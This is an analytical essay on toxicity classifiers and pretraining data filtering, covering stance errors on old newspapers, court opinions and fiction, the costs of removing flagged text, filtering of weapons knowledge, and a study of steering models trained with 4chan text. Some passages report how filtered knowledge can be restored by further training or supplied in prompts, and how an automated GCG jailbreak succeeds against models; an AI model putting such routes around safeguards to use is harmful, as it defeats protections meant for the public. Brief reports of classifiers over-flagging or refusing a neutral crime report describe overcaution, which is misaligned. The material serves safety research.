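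A filter that removed only what GPT-4o called Toxic would do much less damage. Even if all its flags for hate and violence were wrong, FineWeb would lose only about 8% of its pages on the subject (0.3 out of 3.8). A filter with low precision can therefore still remove only a small share of depictions. But it would probably be most likely to remove reports that quote the hate at length.

The 3.9% figure for FineWeb is uncertain. Its largest component is self-inflicted harm, at 1.6%, the category where GPT-4o's precision was lowest. The expert test set had only 12 Toxic pages of this kind. GPT-4o's scores are consistent with finding ten of them and raising seven false alarms, which is too few cases to support an estimate for a whole corpus.

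GPT-4o can also be too lenient towards text written as a report. One passage it labelled Topical relays a researcher's "findings" that microwaves change DNA in ways that can lead to cancer, without mentioning that anyone disputes them. The passage attributes the claim to somebody else, as a news report would, but a reader would still end up believing it.

### Old newspapers and books

Historical text is harder for classifiers because they were trained mostly on modern web comments. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) first tried an existing toxicity classifier on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text largely from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. The classifier, which scores toxicity from 0 to 1, gave 0.99 both to an account of a drunken man cutting his mother's throat and to a Bible passage about tithes and not boiling a young goat in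 its mother's milk. It gave 0.97 to the inscriptions on two French church bells.

The researchers attribute the mistakes on the Bible passage and the bells to archaic language, capital letters and scanning errors. Neither depicts a wrong, so these aren't failures to detect stance. Word lists are no more reliable on old text. In one set of historical newspapers, a word that modern lists treat as an insult to women always referred to a dog or another animal.

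Arnett and colleagues therefore designed their own scale, which is unusual in scoring stance directly:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions stereotypes or violence objectively, without promoting them |
| 1 | Implies a biased belief or hints at violence |
| 2 | Clearly expresses a biased belief, but without aggression or an effort to spread it |
| 3 | Promotes hatred, calls for violence or argues persuasively for a bias |

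A text gets a score for each of five subjects: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A careful history of a massacre should get a 0 for violence, but it would get at least a 3 under the prompt that Maini and colleagues used to score pretraining data.

GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 didn't follow the scale very well. Arnett and colleagues found them generally very sensitive to any description of violence. One test passage was a newspaper report from Washington State about four drunken men who threw goods around a grocery store and knocked down a man who came to the grocer's aid. That man and a constable then knocked out all four. The human annotators gave the passage 0 for violence. The three models, each given four versions of the prompt, refused once and otherwise scored it above 0, with ten of the eleven scores at 2 or 3.

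The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible. The scale gives 0 to an objective mention of violence, but the definition of the violence category includes text that "uncritically describes" it. A neutral crime report fits both descriptions. The prompt also has the model give its score before its reasons, and the question about what in the text "creates aggressive or violent themes" implies that something does. Adding examples to the prompt tended to raise scores, whereas examples had reduced GPT-4's false alarms on counter-speech.

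Human annotators also found the scale difficult, and they sometimes let a passage's subject raise its score. They gave a witness's account of finding a child in a yard a 1 for violence because it "may be upsetting", but they also noted that the text doesn't promote violence, which makes it a 0 by their own definitions. Some of their stated reasons were plainly careless. For three passages, they discussed an outdated word for a Chinese person that appears in none of them. The reference set also had only 15 passages, so comparisons with these labels are rough.

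The researchers used Llama 3.1 to label two million samples, then trained Celadon, a small classifier that runs about 40 times faster, on those labels. Celadon matched Llama's violence score on 80% of held-out texts. It matched the other scores more often, but nearly all of those were 0, so a classifier that always answered 0 would also have scored well. These figures measure only agreement with Llama, so they don't show how often Celadon is right about stance.

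Arnett and colleagues expected both Llama and Celadon to be oversensitive, so they made the consequences lenient. They add up a text's five scores and act on the total:

- They leave a text alone if the total is 3 or less and no single score is a 3.
- If the total is 4 to 6, or one score is 3 and the rest are 0, Llama writes a content warning, which can state that the text isn't toxic after all.
- If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the text to remove the toxicity while keeping its style, or returns it unchanged if it finds nothing wrong.

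These rules keep the crime report from being rewritten, because violence alone can contribute at most 3 points and a text with no other score above 0 can get only a warning. The rules are less sensible for endorsement. A pamphlet that calls for the massacre of a racial group would get 3 for race and 3 for violence, and with a total of 6 it would stay in the corpus as written, with a warning attached. A history of religious and racial persecution that Llama misjudged could reach 7 across three subjects and become eligible for rewriting. Adding up the scores gives lower totals to texts with only one or two kinds of victim, which has little to do with whether those texts approve of the harm.

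### Court records

Courts have to record wrongs in detail, including what people said. For *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) collected about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text and ran toxicity filters on part of it. They point out that professional rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom forbid judges and lawyers from using openly biased language. When a slur appears in a modern opinion, the judge is usually quoting the evidence, often in a discrimination case. A text's source can therefore be better evidence of its stance than its vocabulary.

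The filters had no access to that kind of evidence. The researchers compared four of them on sentences from three Supreme Court decisions:

| Decision | The sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | The Court explains that a majority doesn't have to be shielded from unfair treatment | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | The Court quotes a ban on interracial marriage, which it then strikes down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
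| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | The Court rules that a Black descendant of slaves is not a citizen | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Only the *Dred Scott* sentence endorses a wrong, and all four filters scored it below the quotation in *Loving*. A developer could easily choose a cut-off that deletes the decision legalising interracial marriage and keeps the one denying Black Americans citizenship. Henderson and colleagues think the archaic language of *Dred Scott* may explain its low scores.

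Three hand-picked sentences can't give an error rate, but the researchers found a similar pattern on a larger scale. The share of sentences that filters flagged as toxic rose sharply in civil rights cases between 1950 and 1970, when the courts were dismantling legal segregation, probably because judges were quoting racist laws to strike them down. This explanation is plausible, but Henderson and colleagues didn't read the flagged sentences to check how many were quotations, so the number of mistakes is unknown.

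They also found that scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points when they took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen scored as most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. Some of that drop may be correct, since context can reveal that a sentence is a quotation. But the scores also fell for passages that were toxic under any reasonable definition, so part of the drop seems to come from the extra words diluting the toxic ones.

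The same classifier can therefore make opposite errors depending on how much text it scores at once. Scoring each sentence separately and taking the highest score will flag court opinions for what they quote. Scoring longer passages will flag fewer quotations, but it will also miss more endorsements surrounded by ordinary sentences.

### Books, scripts and stories

The evidence on fiction is thinner than the evidence on news or counter-speech. Researchers have measured how often classifiers flag books and scripts, but they didn't have readers judge the stance of the flagged passages. The tests are also old by 2026 standards, and current leading models would probably do better.

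*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) is the usual source for the claim that toxicity filters penalise literature. Before training models on filtered data, the researchers measured the contents of the Pile, a public corpus drawn from 22 sources. Its books scored well above the corpus average for profanity, toxicity and sexual content, and also for quality. The researchers suggest that books are well edited but contain strong language and erotic subjects.

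This doesn't show how many of the flags were wrong. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, and Longpre and colleagues state that they had no ground truth, so "toxic" means only that the classifier flagged the text. A book could score high because a villain uses a slur, because the author uses one in their own voice, or because it contains a sex scene that a filter for explicit material should flag. Somebody would have to read the passages to tell these cases apart. The category also covers books in general, so a high average needn't come from novels.

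The high quality scores also don't show whether the books endorse what they depict, because a well-written book can still endorse something terrible. High scores were to be expected, since the quality classifier had learned what good text looks like from Wikipedia, selected websites and books.

The most direct test of how classifiers treat fiction is *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024), which ran 81 real scripts from popular American television shows through OpenAI's moderation service. The service flagged 69% of them, including half of those rated TV-PG, which means a show may be unsuitable only for younger children. Violence was by far the most common reason. The service also flagged 18.6% of the scripts that GPT-3.5 wrote from synopses of the shows, and 17.2% of those that GPT-4 wrote.

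Length could account for much of the difference between real and generated scripts. The real ones averaged 11,728 words, and in a pilot test the generated ones averaged 576. If each stretch of 576 words had an independent 18% chance of being flagged, a script twenty times as long would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.82²⁰). The generated scripts were probably also milder, and GPT-4 sometimes declined to write the scene.

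OpenAI defines its violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so a flag on a superhero's fight scene is correct, and the 69% is not a false positive rate. Mahomed and colleagues argue that such a standard would block much of popular culture, which is a criticism of the definition. Their figure measures how much television depicts violence, but not whether it endorses that violence.

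Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, extended this work to five services and added films. They treated some material as acceptable because of its age rating, but the services were still likely to flag violence in it, for example in PG-13 films. The services made fewer mistakes on longer creative text than on short user posts, perhaps because of the dilution that Henderson and colleagues observed. Age ratings are only a rough substitute for stance, since a PG-13 film can celebrate revenge and a harrowing film for adults can condemn what it shows.

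Classifiers also miss unsuitable content in fiction. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's analysis of how people use its chatbot, describes a group of conversations in which users asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged 60% of these conversations and 31% of those in another group, about unrestrained fictional roleplay. Anthropic listed both groups as cases where its classifiers may flag too little. *Kahaani* (2024), which describes a storytelling system for children, tested language models on stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. GPT-4o judged 9% of the unsuitable stories to be suitable, and Gemma 2 27B misjudged 42%.

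Complaints from writers suggest too much flagging. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who used language models said moderation kept them from subjects they wanted to write about. *Beyond Automation* (2025) describes an AI system that mistook a game-like story for a real mission with violent intent. The story was about Jing Ke, who tried to assassinate the king of Qin in 227 BCE, and the system eventually recognized it as fiction. These accounts are believable, but they can't show how common the problem is.

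Labelling excerpts from novels would be hard even for careful readers. One of the 15 passages that Arnett and colleagues labelled by hand comes from an adventure story. A character shouts a racist insult, and the narrator then threatens a Black man with a revolver. The annotators gave the passage 1 for violence, reasoning that the narrator "seems like a character the reader should not empathize with". They gave it 2 for race, partly because of the character's insult and partly because of a demeaning description by the narrator. Whether readers are supposed to dislike this narrator depends on the rest of the story, but the annotators had only this passage of under 200 words.

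## What does a model lose when flagged text is removed?

A model trained on filtered text writes less abuse. It is also somewhat worse at recognising abuse, and often worse at answering ordinary questions and at predicting text by and about minorities. Most of the experiments that measured these declines date from 2021 to 2023 and used small models. Since then, the main filtering studies have removed dangerous technical knowledge instead of abuse, and have found fewer measurable side effects.

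### Lighter and heavier filters

Longpre and colleagues ran the most thorough of the older experiments, training 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on differently filtered copies of C4 and the Pile. They scored each document for toxicity with Perspective and dropped those above a threshold, which they set at five levels from 0.95 (the lightest filter) to 0.3 (the heaviest). They also tried an inverse filter, which drops the documents with the lowest scores.

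They tested each model in three ways. For toxicity identification, they trained it further on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text, then had it classify new ones. For toxic generation, they gave it prompts and scored its continuations with Perspective. For question answering, they used about 30 public datasets on general subjects. The table shows the results for C4, relative to a model trained on all of it:

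| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7% |

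The heaviest filter halved toxic generation but harmed toxicity identification the most. The inverse filter gave the best identification on all four test sets, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it for models built to detect toxicity.

The average loss was not spread evenly across the tests. Under the heaviest filter, scores on two of the identification tests fell by less than two points. Scores on the other two, which came from a collection of examples written to fool classifiers called DynaHate, fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per filter, so some of these differences may be chance. If the pattern is real, later training on labelled examples may make up for the missing abusive text better in easy cases than in hard ones.

 

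Longpre and colleagues caution that the loss in question answering may come from having less training data overall, since the 0.5 filter removed nearly a quarter of the corpus. Training a model on a random three-quarters of C4 would have helped to settle this, but they don't report one. The inverse filter removed more text than the 0.9 filter did, and question answering improved, which is some evidence that quantity isn't the whole explanation.

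It's also unclear how much of the removed text depicted or endorsed a wrong. Mendu and colleagues found that less than a tenth of the pages in Common Crawl or C4 discussed or promoted any of their five kinds of harm. Perspective also penalises swearing and rudeness, so much of the quarter that the 0.5 filter removed probably neither depicted nor endorsed a serious wrong. To isolate the effect of stance, researchers would have to compare a model trained on a corpus without its endorsements to one trained on the same corpus without its depictions, which nobody seems to have done.

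Longpre and colleagues tested the removal of books, which had scored high for toxicity. Books made up about 7% of the Pile, and without them question answering fell by 2.7%, identification by 1.3% and toxic generation by 6.2%. Removing books was a less efficient way to make the model less toxic than the 0.7 filter, which removed slightly more of the Pile but cut toxic generation by 18.1% and identification by only 1.0%.

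### Text by and about minorities

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered C4 at much stricter Perspective thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. (The thresholds in the two studies aren't comparable. Welbl's team found that only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more, partly because the standard version leaves out pages with listed bad words, which Longpre's version included.)

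A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted unseen text less well than an unfiltered model of the same size, especially when the text was toxic. In the documents that Perspective scored as most toxic, the unfiltered model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 7%, and the filtered model gave it about 3%. In the least toxic documents, the figures were 10% and 8.5%. Overall, the filtered model performed about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

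Filtering is partly meant to make a model worse at predicting toxic text, but the strictest filter also made toxic text harder to detect. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to identify toxic text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

The losses on harmless text are harder to defend. Using sentences from Wikipedia, Welbl and colleagues found that the unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened predictions more for the text about women. Among the ethnic groups they compared, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English.

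The likely cause is the classifier. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of toxicity. A filter that uses it then removes harmless writing about the group along with the attacks. The testimony of the child on the bus would be at risk both because it names a group and because it quotes an insult.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found similar damage in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, and researchers often cite the two papers together. But Xu's team detoxified GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after pretraining rather than filtering its pretraining corpus. Their methods included training it further on harmless comments and steering its output with a toxicity classifier. One steering method made perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 2.1 times as high on harmless tweets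 in White-aligned English and 4.3 times as high on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. This supports the explanation about biased toxicity labels, but it's only indirect evidence about filtering.

Xu and colleagues also mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. That is a plain case of avoidance.

### The case for removal

Removing flagged text reduces abuse. The filtered models of Welbl and colleagues were less toxic according to both human raters and Perspective's scores. When the prompts were tweets in African-American English, the average human toxicity score fell from 0.11 for the unfiltered model to 0.02 for the most strictly filtered one. The samples were small, with 100 continuations per setting, but they suggest that speakers of a dialect may get fewer insults from a filtered model even though it predicts their dialect less well.

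A model also loses fairly little under moderate filtering. In the experiments on C4, the 0.7 threshold cut toxic generation by almost a quarter and reduced performance on the other two measures by less than 2%. A developer building a coding assistant might reasonably accept that loss. Some material, such as sexual abuse of children, should be removed whatever a model might learn from it.

The main alternative is to leave the corpus alone and filter the model's output. Welbl and colleagues counted how often at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic, according to Perspective:

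| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 87% |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 41% |
| Filtering of output only | 31% |
| Both | 8% |

Output filtering worked better than the strictest training filter, and using both worked best. But anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the output filter, so the case for removing flagged text from training data is stronger for open models than for models that stay on a company's servers.

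### What developers have chosen

Meta filtered the training data for its open Llama 2 models lightly. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it excluded some sites with a lot of personal information but did no additional filtering. It wanted to make the models usable for more tasks, including hate speech classification, and to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups. It also expected the models to need fewer examples in later safety training.

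Before safety training, the largest Llama 2 model produced toxic text in 24.6% of cases on a standard test, compared with 21.8% for the largest Llama 1 model. Meta speculated that its light filtering of the training data might be why Llama 2 did no better than other models on toxicity.

Meta estimated that only about 0.2% of its English documents were toxic. This probably underestimates how many contained hate, because Meta averaged the scores of all the lines in a document, which dilutes the score of a hateful line. Meta also used a HateBERT classifier trained on ToxiGen, and that classifier missed most of the hateful statements in the tests by Gligorić and colleagues.

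More recent documents from developers usually mention filtering but give few details. OpenAI states that it filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open models, for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI says only that safety classifiers help to "prevent or reduce" the use of harmful or sensitive content. Neither statement specifies whether a war novel or a report of a hate crime would count as harmful. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) observed in *Deep Ignorance* that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the results.

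### Withholding dangerous know-how

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that filtering did not reduce the number of training examples. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would give 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant drop on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology.

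Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can poorly predict how well it works as a filter. A classifier using Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on artificial test documents, but adding it as a second filtering step made the filtered model slightly better at answering the dangerous questions. They suggest this happened because real web pages differed too much from the test documents.

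O'Brien and colleagues tested removal more severely. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, giving filtered and unfiltered models the same amount of training. They aimed to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with harmless proxy questions.

The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A milder version used the same list for most of training, but in the last phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and could let them through. The first test below is multiple choice. In the second, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing gives 25% on both.

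| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier review in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the second test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and general performance hardly changed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

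The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of related biology papers. The protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker, though good training material might be hard to get. The protection also fails when the prompt supplies the information. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what was filtered out.

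The word list was imprecise and included "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In a test set where over a third of the documents were real targets, only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. That share would be lower on the open web. The general tests may not cover what the models lost. More precise filters are possible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medical knowledge as the target. For a model of 1.8 billion parameters, learning medicine then took about 7,000 times as much computing power, and the effect grew with model size.

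### Why abuse is different

These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, who found that models trained only on the safest text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on those models and confirmed that filtering had not made them consistently more robust.

They suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. Dangerous technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work it out. Being abusive or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. A model can combine the three ordinary words in "Immigrants are vermin" without having seen the sentence. This would explain why even Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter left so many toxic continuations.

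O'Brien and colleagues present this explanation as speculation, and the studies differ in too many ways to prove it. For instance, their models had no chat training, and they tested factual knowledge instead of behaviour. But the explanation fits the results so far. It implies that a filter for know-how can reasonably ignore stance, because an article that condemns a poisoning and prints the recipe teaches the recipe as well as a manual would. The article about Councillor Hale's trial teaches no dangerous skill, and removing it would deprive the model of an example of a judge explaining what was wrong with the speech.

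## Does keeping harmful text make a model easier to steer?

Developers usually filter toxic text out of training data to make the finished model less toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that this can backfire. In their experiments, models trained on some toxic text were easier to steer away from toxicity than a model that had seen almost none, and often ended up less toxic. Steering means changing a trained model's output during use, with a prompt, a tag or a shift in its internal activations.

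The experiment found a real advantage, but the models were small, the advantage depends on which test is used, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The toxic text came from the forum 4chan, where hateful posts mostly endorse the hatred in them, so the experiment can't show whether depictions of wrongdoing would help in the same way.

Li and colleagues drew on earlier research suggesting that post-training bypasses a model's mechanism for producing toxic text without removing it. They reasoned that if developers can't remove a model's concept of toxicity, they might do better to strengthen it, because a clear concept is easier to find and suppress.

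### Entangled features

A language model turns text into activations, which are long lists of numbers. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers, and researchers call such concepts features. A developer who knows the direction for toxicity can push the activations the opposite way while the model writes.

A model has more features than its activations have dimensions, so some of the directions that represent them have to overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for immigration, a developer who steers the model away from toxicity to reduce abuse also steers it away from the subject of immigration.

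Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. The entanglement of a feature is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. The definition uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere just as much as identical ones.

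When *N* features share *M* dimensions and *N* is larger than *M*, the largest entanglement can't be lower than

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or 0.43. The squared cosines of all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, must add up to at least *N*²/*M*, which is 36 here. The 12 self-pairs contribute 12, so the other 132 pairs must contribute at least 24, an average of 0.18. At least one pair must therefore have an absolute cosine of √0.18 or more. The average entanglement of the 12 features can't be below 0.43 either.

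One feature can still have much lower entanglement than the rest if the others lie closer together. Making toxicity easier to isolate may therefore make other features harder to isolate.

### A toy model

Li and colleagues tested whether rare features are more entangled by training a tiny transformer whose activations had four dimensions. Its training data came from three Markov chains, which are random processes that choose each symbol based on the previous one. Each chain had four distinct sequences, so the model had 12 features to represent. They made one chain rarer than the other two, varied how rare it was, and trained the model ten times on each mixture.

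The rare chain's features became much less entangled as its share of the data grew, approaching the other features' average of about 0.8. By analogy, a filtered corpus contains so little toxic text that a model might entangle toxicity with more common concepts, and adding toxic text might separate them.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides some independent support for the idea that frequency matters. It found that models tended to represent a factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, as a clean linear pattern when the two names often occurred together in the pretraining text. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than attitudes.

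### Adding 4chan to C4

Li and colleagues then used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every copy on the same amount of C4, the cleaned-up web corpus, and varied the amount of 4chan text so that it made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained two models per mixture. Because the amount of C4 was constant, the loss of clean text can't explain any of the differences, but the mixed models trained on more text overall (up to 25.7 billion tokens, compared with 20.1 billion).

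The 4chan posts carried no labels. The models learned to predict them like any other text.

General ability hardly changed, with an average score of 51% or 52% on eight standard tests for every mixture. But the models became steadily better at recognising toxic statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written sentences about 13 demographic groups. Longpre and colleagues had found the same relationship when they filtered data.

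The researchers also trained a linear probe on each attention head, a small component of the network, to separate toxic ToxiGen sentences from harmless ones. The probes were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model, but only by about 0.9 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This average somewhat understates the practical difference, because steering uses only the heads with the most accurate probes, and the mixed model had more heads with high probe accuracy.

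The probes are indirect evidence about entanglement, which the researchers measured only in the toy model. Calculating it for Olmo-1B would require a list of the model's other features, which nobody has. A more accurate probe means that toxicity is easier to detect in the activations, but the direction for toxicity could still overlap with the directions for other subjects.

Some evidence suggests that keeping harmful text makes a model easier to steer. Researchers compared a model trained on clean text with one trained on a mix of clean and toxic text, listing the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic entries for the clean model and 11 for the mixed one, which they took as evidence that the mixed model had a better concept of toxicity. But the clean model's list includes "Gay", and the mixed model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews" alongside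 "stupid" and "worst". Steering away from these directions could discourage a model from mentioning these groups as well as from insulting them.

### Steering the models

The main steering method was inference-time intervention, which researchers first developed to make models more truthful. It works in three steps:

- Train a probe on every attention head, using examples labelled toxic or harmless.
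- Choose the heads whose probes are most accurate, in this case the best 30.
- While the model writes, shift the activations of those heads away from toxicity by a fixed amount.

Li and colleagues tested three strengths of shift and a plain prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output. They had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to elicit toxic continuations. The table gives Perspective API's scores for the continuations on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows language-modelling loss on ordinary web text, a measure of prediction error that rises when steering damages the model.

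| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
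| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, adding 4chan text to the training data made the model more toxic, raising its ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 49.5. With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the model trained without it, scoring 16.3 against 36.3, and the loss was almost the same.

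Strong steering reduced the mixed model's toxicity score to 2.6 but raised its loss to 3.23. At that loss, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 4%, down from about 7% before steering. Few developers would accept predictions that much worse in exchange for a lower toxicity score.

The same steering strength can damage some models more than others, so it's fairer to compare them at similar losses. On ToxiGen, the mixed model does much better, scoring 8.2 (lower is better) at a loss of 2.85, compared with the clean model's 19.8 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model is slightly ahead at those settings, with 13.3 against 14.3. The mixed model is ahead under lighter steering, scoring 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, compared with the clean model's 20.4 at 2.72.

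The weakly steered mixed model beat MEDA and INST, two methods that add toxicity annotations to pretraining text. Li and colleagues write that it beat all the baselines, but the strongly steered clean model was less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (13.3 versus 20.1), though its loss was higher.

The advantage may be larger on ToxiGen because the researchers seem to have used ToxiGen's labels to find the steering directions. If so, RealToxicityPrompts is the better test of whether a direction works on unfamiliar text, and the advantage there is modest.

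I find the prompting result more surprising.

The polite instruction had almost no effect on the clean model's RealToxicityPrompts score, but it cut the mixed model's score from 46.1 to 24.8 without raising the loss. Prompting uses no probes or labelled examples, so a steering direction fitted to one dataset can't explain the drop.

Steered toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. Recognition of toxic statements kept improving up to 25%, so a better concept of toxicity can't be the whole explanation for easier steering. Perhaps training on a lot of abuse also makes a model more likely to produce it.

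### Fine-tuning and adversarial prompts

Most developers rely on further training to make a model behave well, so the more practical question is whether toxic pretraining text helps there. Li and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers. Lower scores are better:

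| Share of 4chan text | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan text made little difference. With DPO, it more than halved the RealToxicityPrompts score and barely changed the loss (2.73 with 10% 4chan text, 2.71 without). Strongly steering the clean model produced a similar score, but with a loss of 2.88. The DPO result is better evidence for the claim than the steering results, because DPO doesn't depend on a hand-picked direction and the benefit appears on both tests.

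The evidence on adversarial prompts is weaker. The researchers used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. They ran it on 200 requests. The attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% of the time against the model trained with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the success rate fell to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 4chan text.

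That gap is 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance. The strongly steered mixed model also had a much higher loss than the strongly steered clean one, and a damaged model may fail to produce a harmful answer because it can't produce a good answer of any kind.

Without steering, the clean model complied with harmful requests slightly less often than the model trained with harmful text. Later papers sometimes overstate the study's findings. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that removing harmful content can make models more prone to comply with harmful requests.

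### What the 4chan text added

The experiment added a concentrated source of abuse rather than keeping the harmful text that a filter would have removed from an ordinary corpus. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), which describes the 4chan dataset, reports that only 37% of the posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective, although Li and colleagues treat 4chan as almost completely toxic. Even at that rate, mixing in 10% 4chan text would raise the toxic share about sevenfold, from the 0.6% that Welbl and colleagues found in C4 to about 4%, ignoring differences in length between posts and web pages.

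The other 63% of the posts could also affect steering, because 4chan is conversational, anonymous and full of slang, while C4 is mostly edited web pages. A model trained on both might learn to separate the two styles, and steering might then push it out of the forum style. This could explain part of the fall in toxicity, but it can't easily explain why the probes improved, because ToxiGen's sentences don't read like forum posts. The 4chan dataset includes a Perspective score for every post, so researchers could add only low-scoring posts to one model's training data and only high-scoring posts to another's. If both models became easier to steer, style would be the likely cause.

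A further problem is that nobody labelled the 4chan posts as endorsing, reporting or condemning, though a forum known for hate speech is a poor source of careful depiction. Mendu and colleagues estimate that C4 has about nine pages that discuss hate or violence for each page that promotes them, yet the clean model was still harder to steer.

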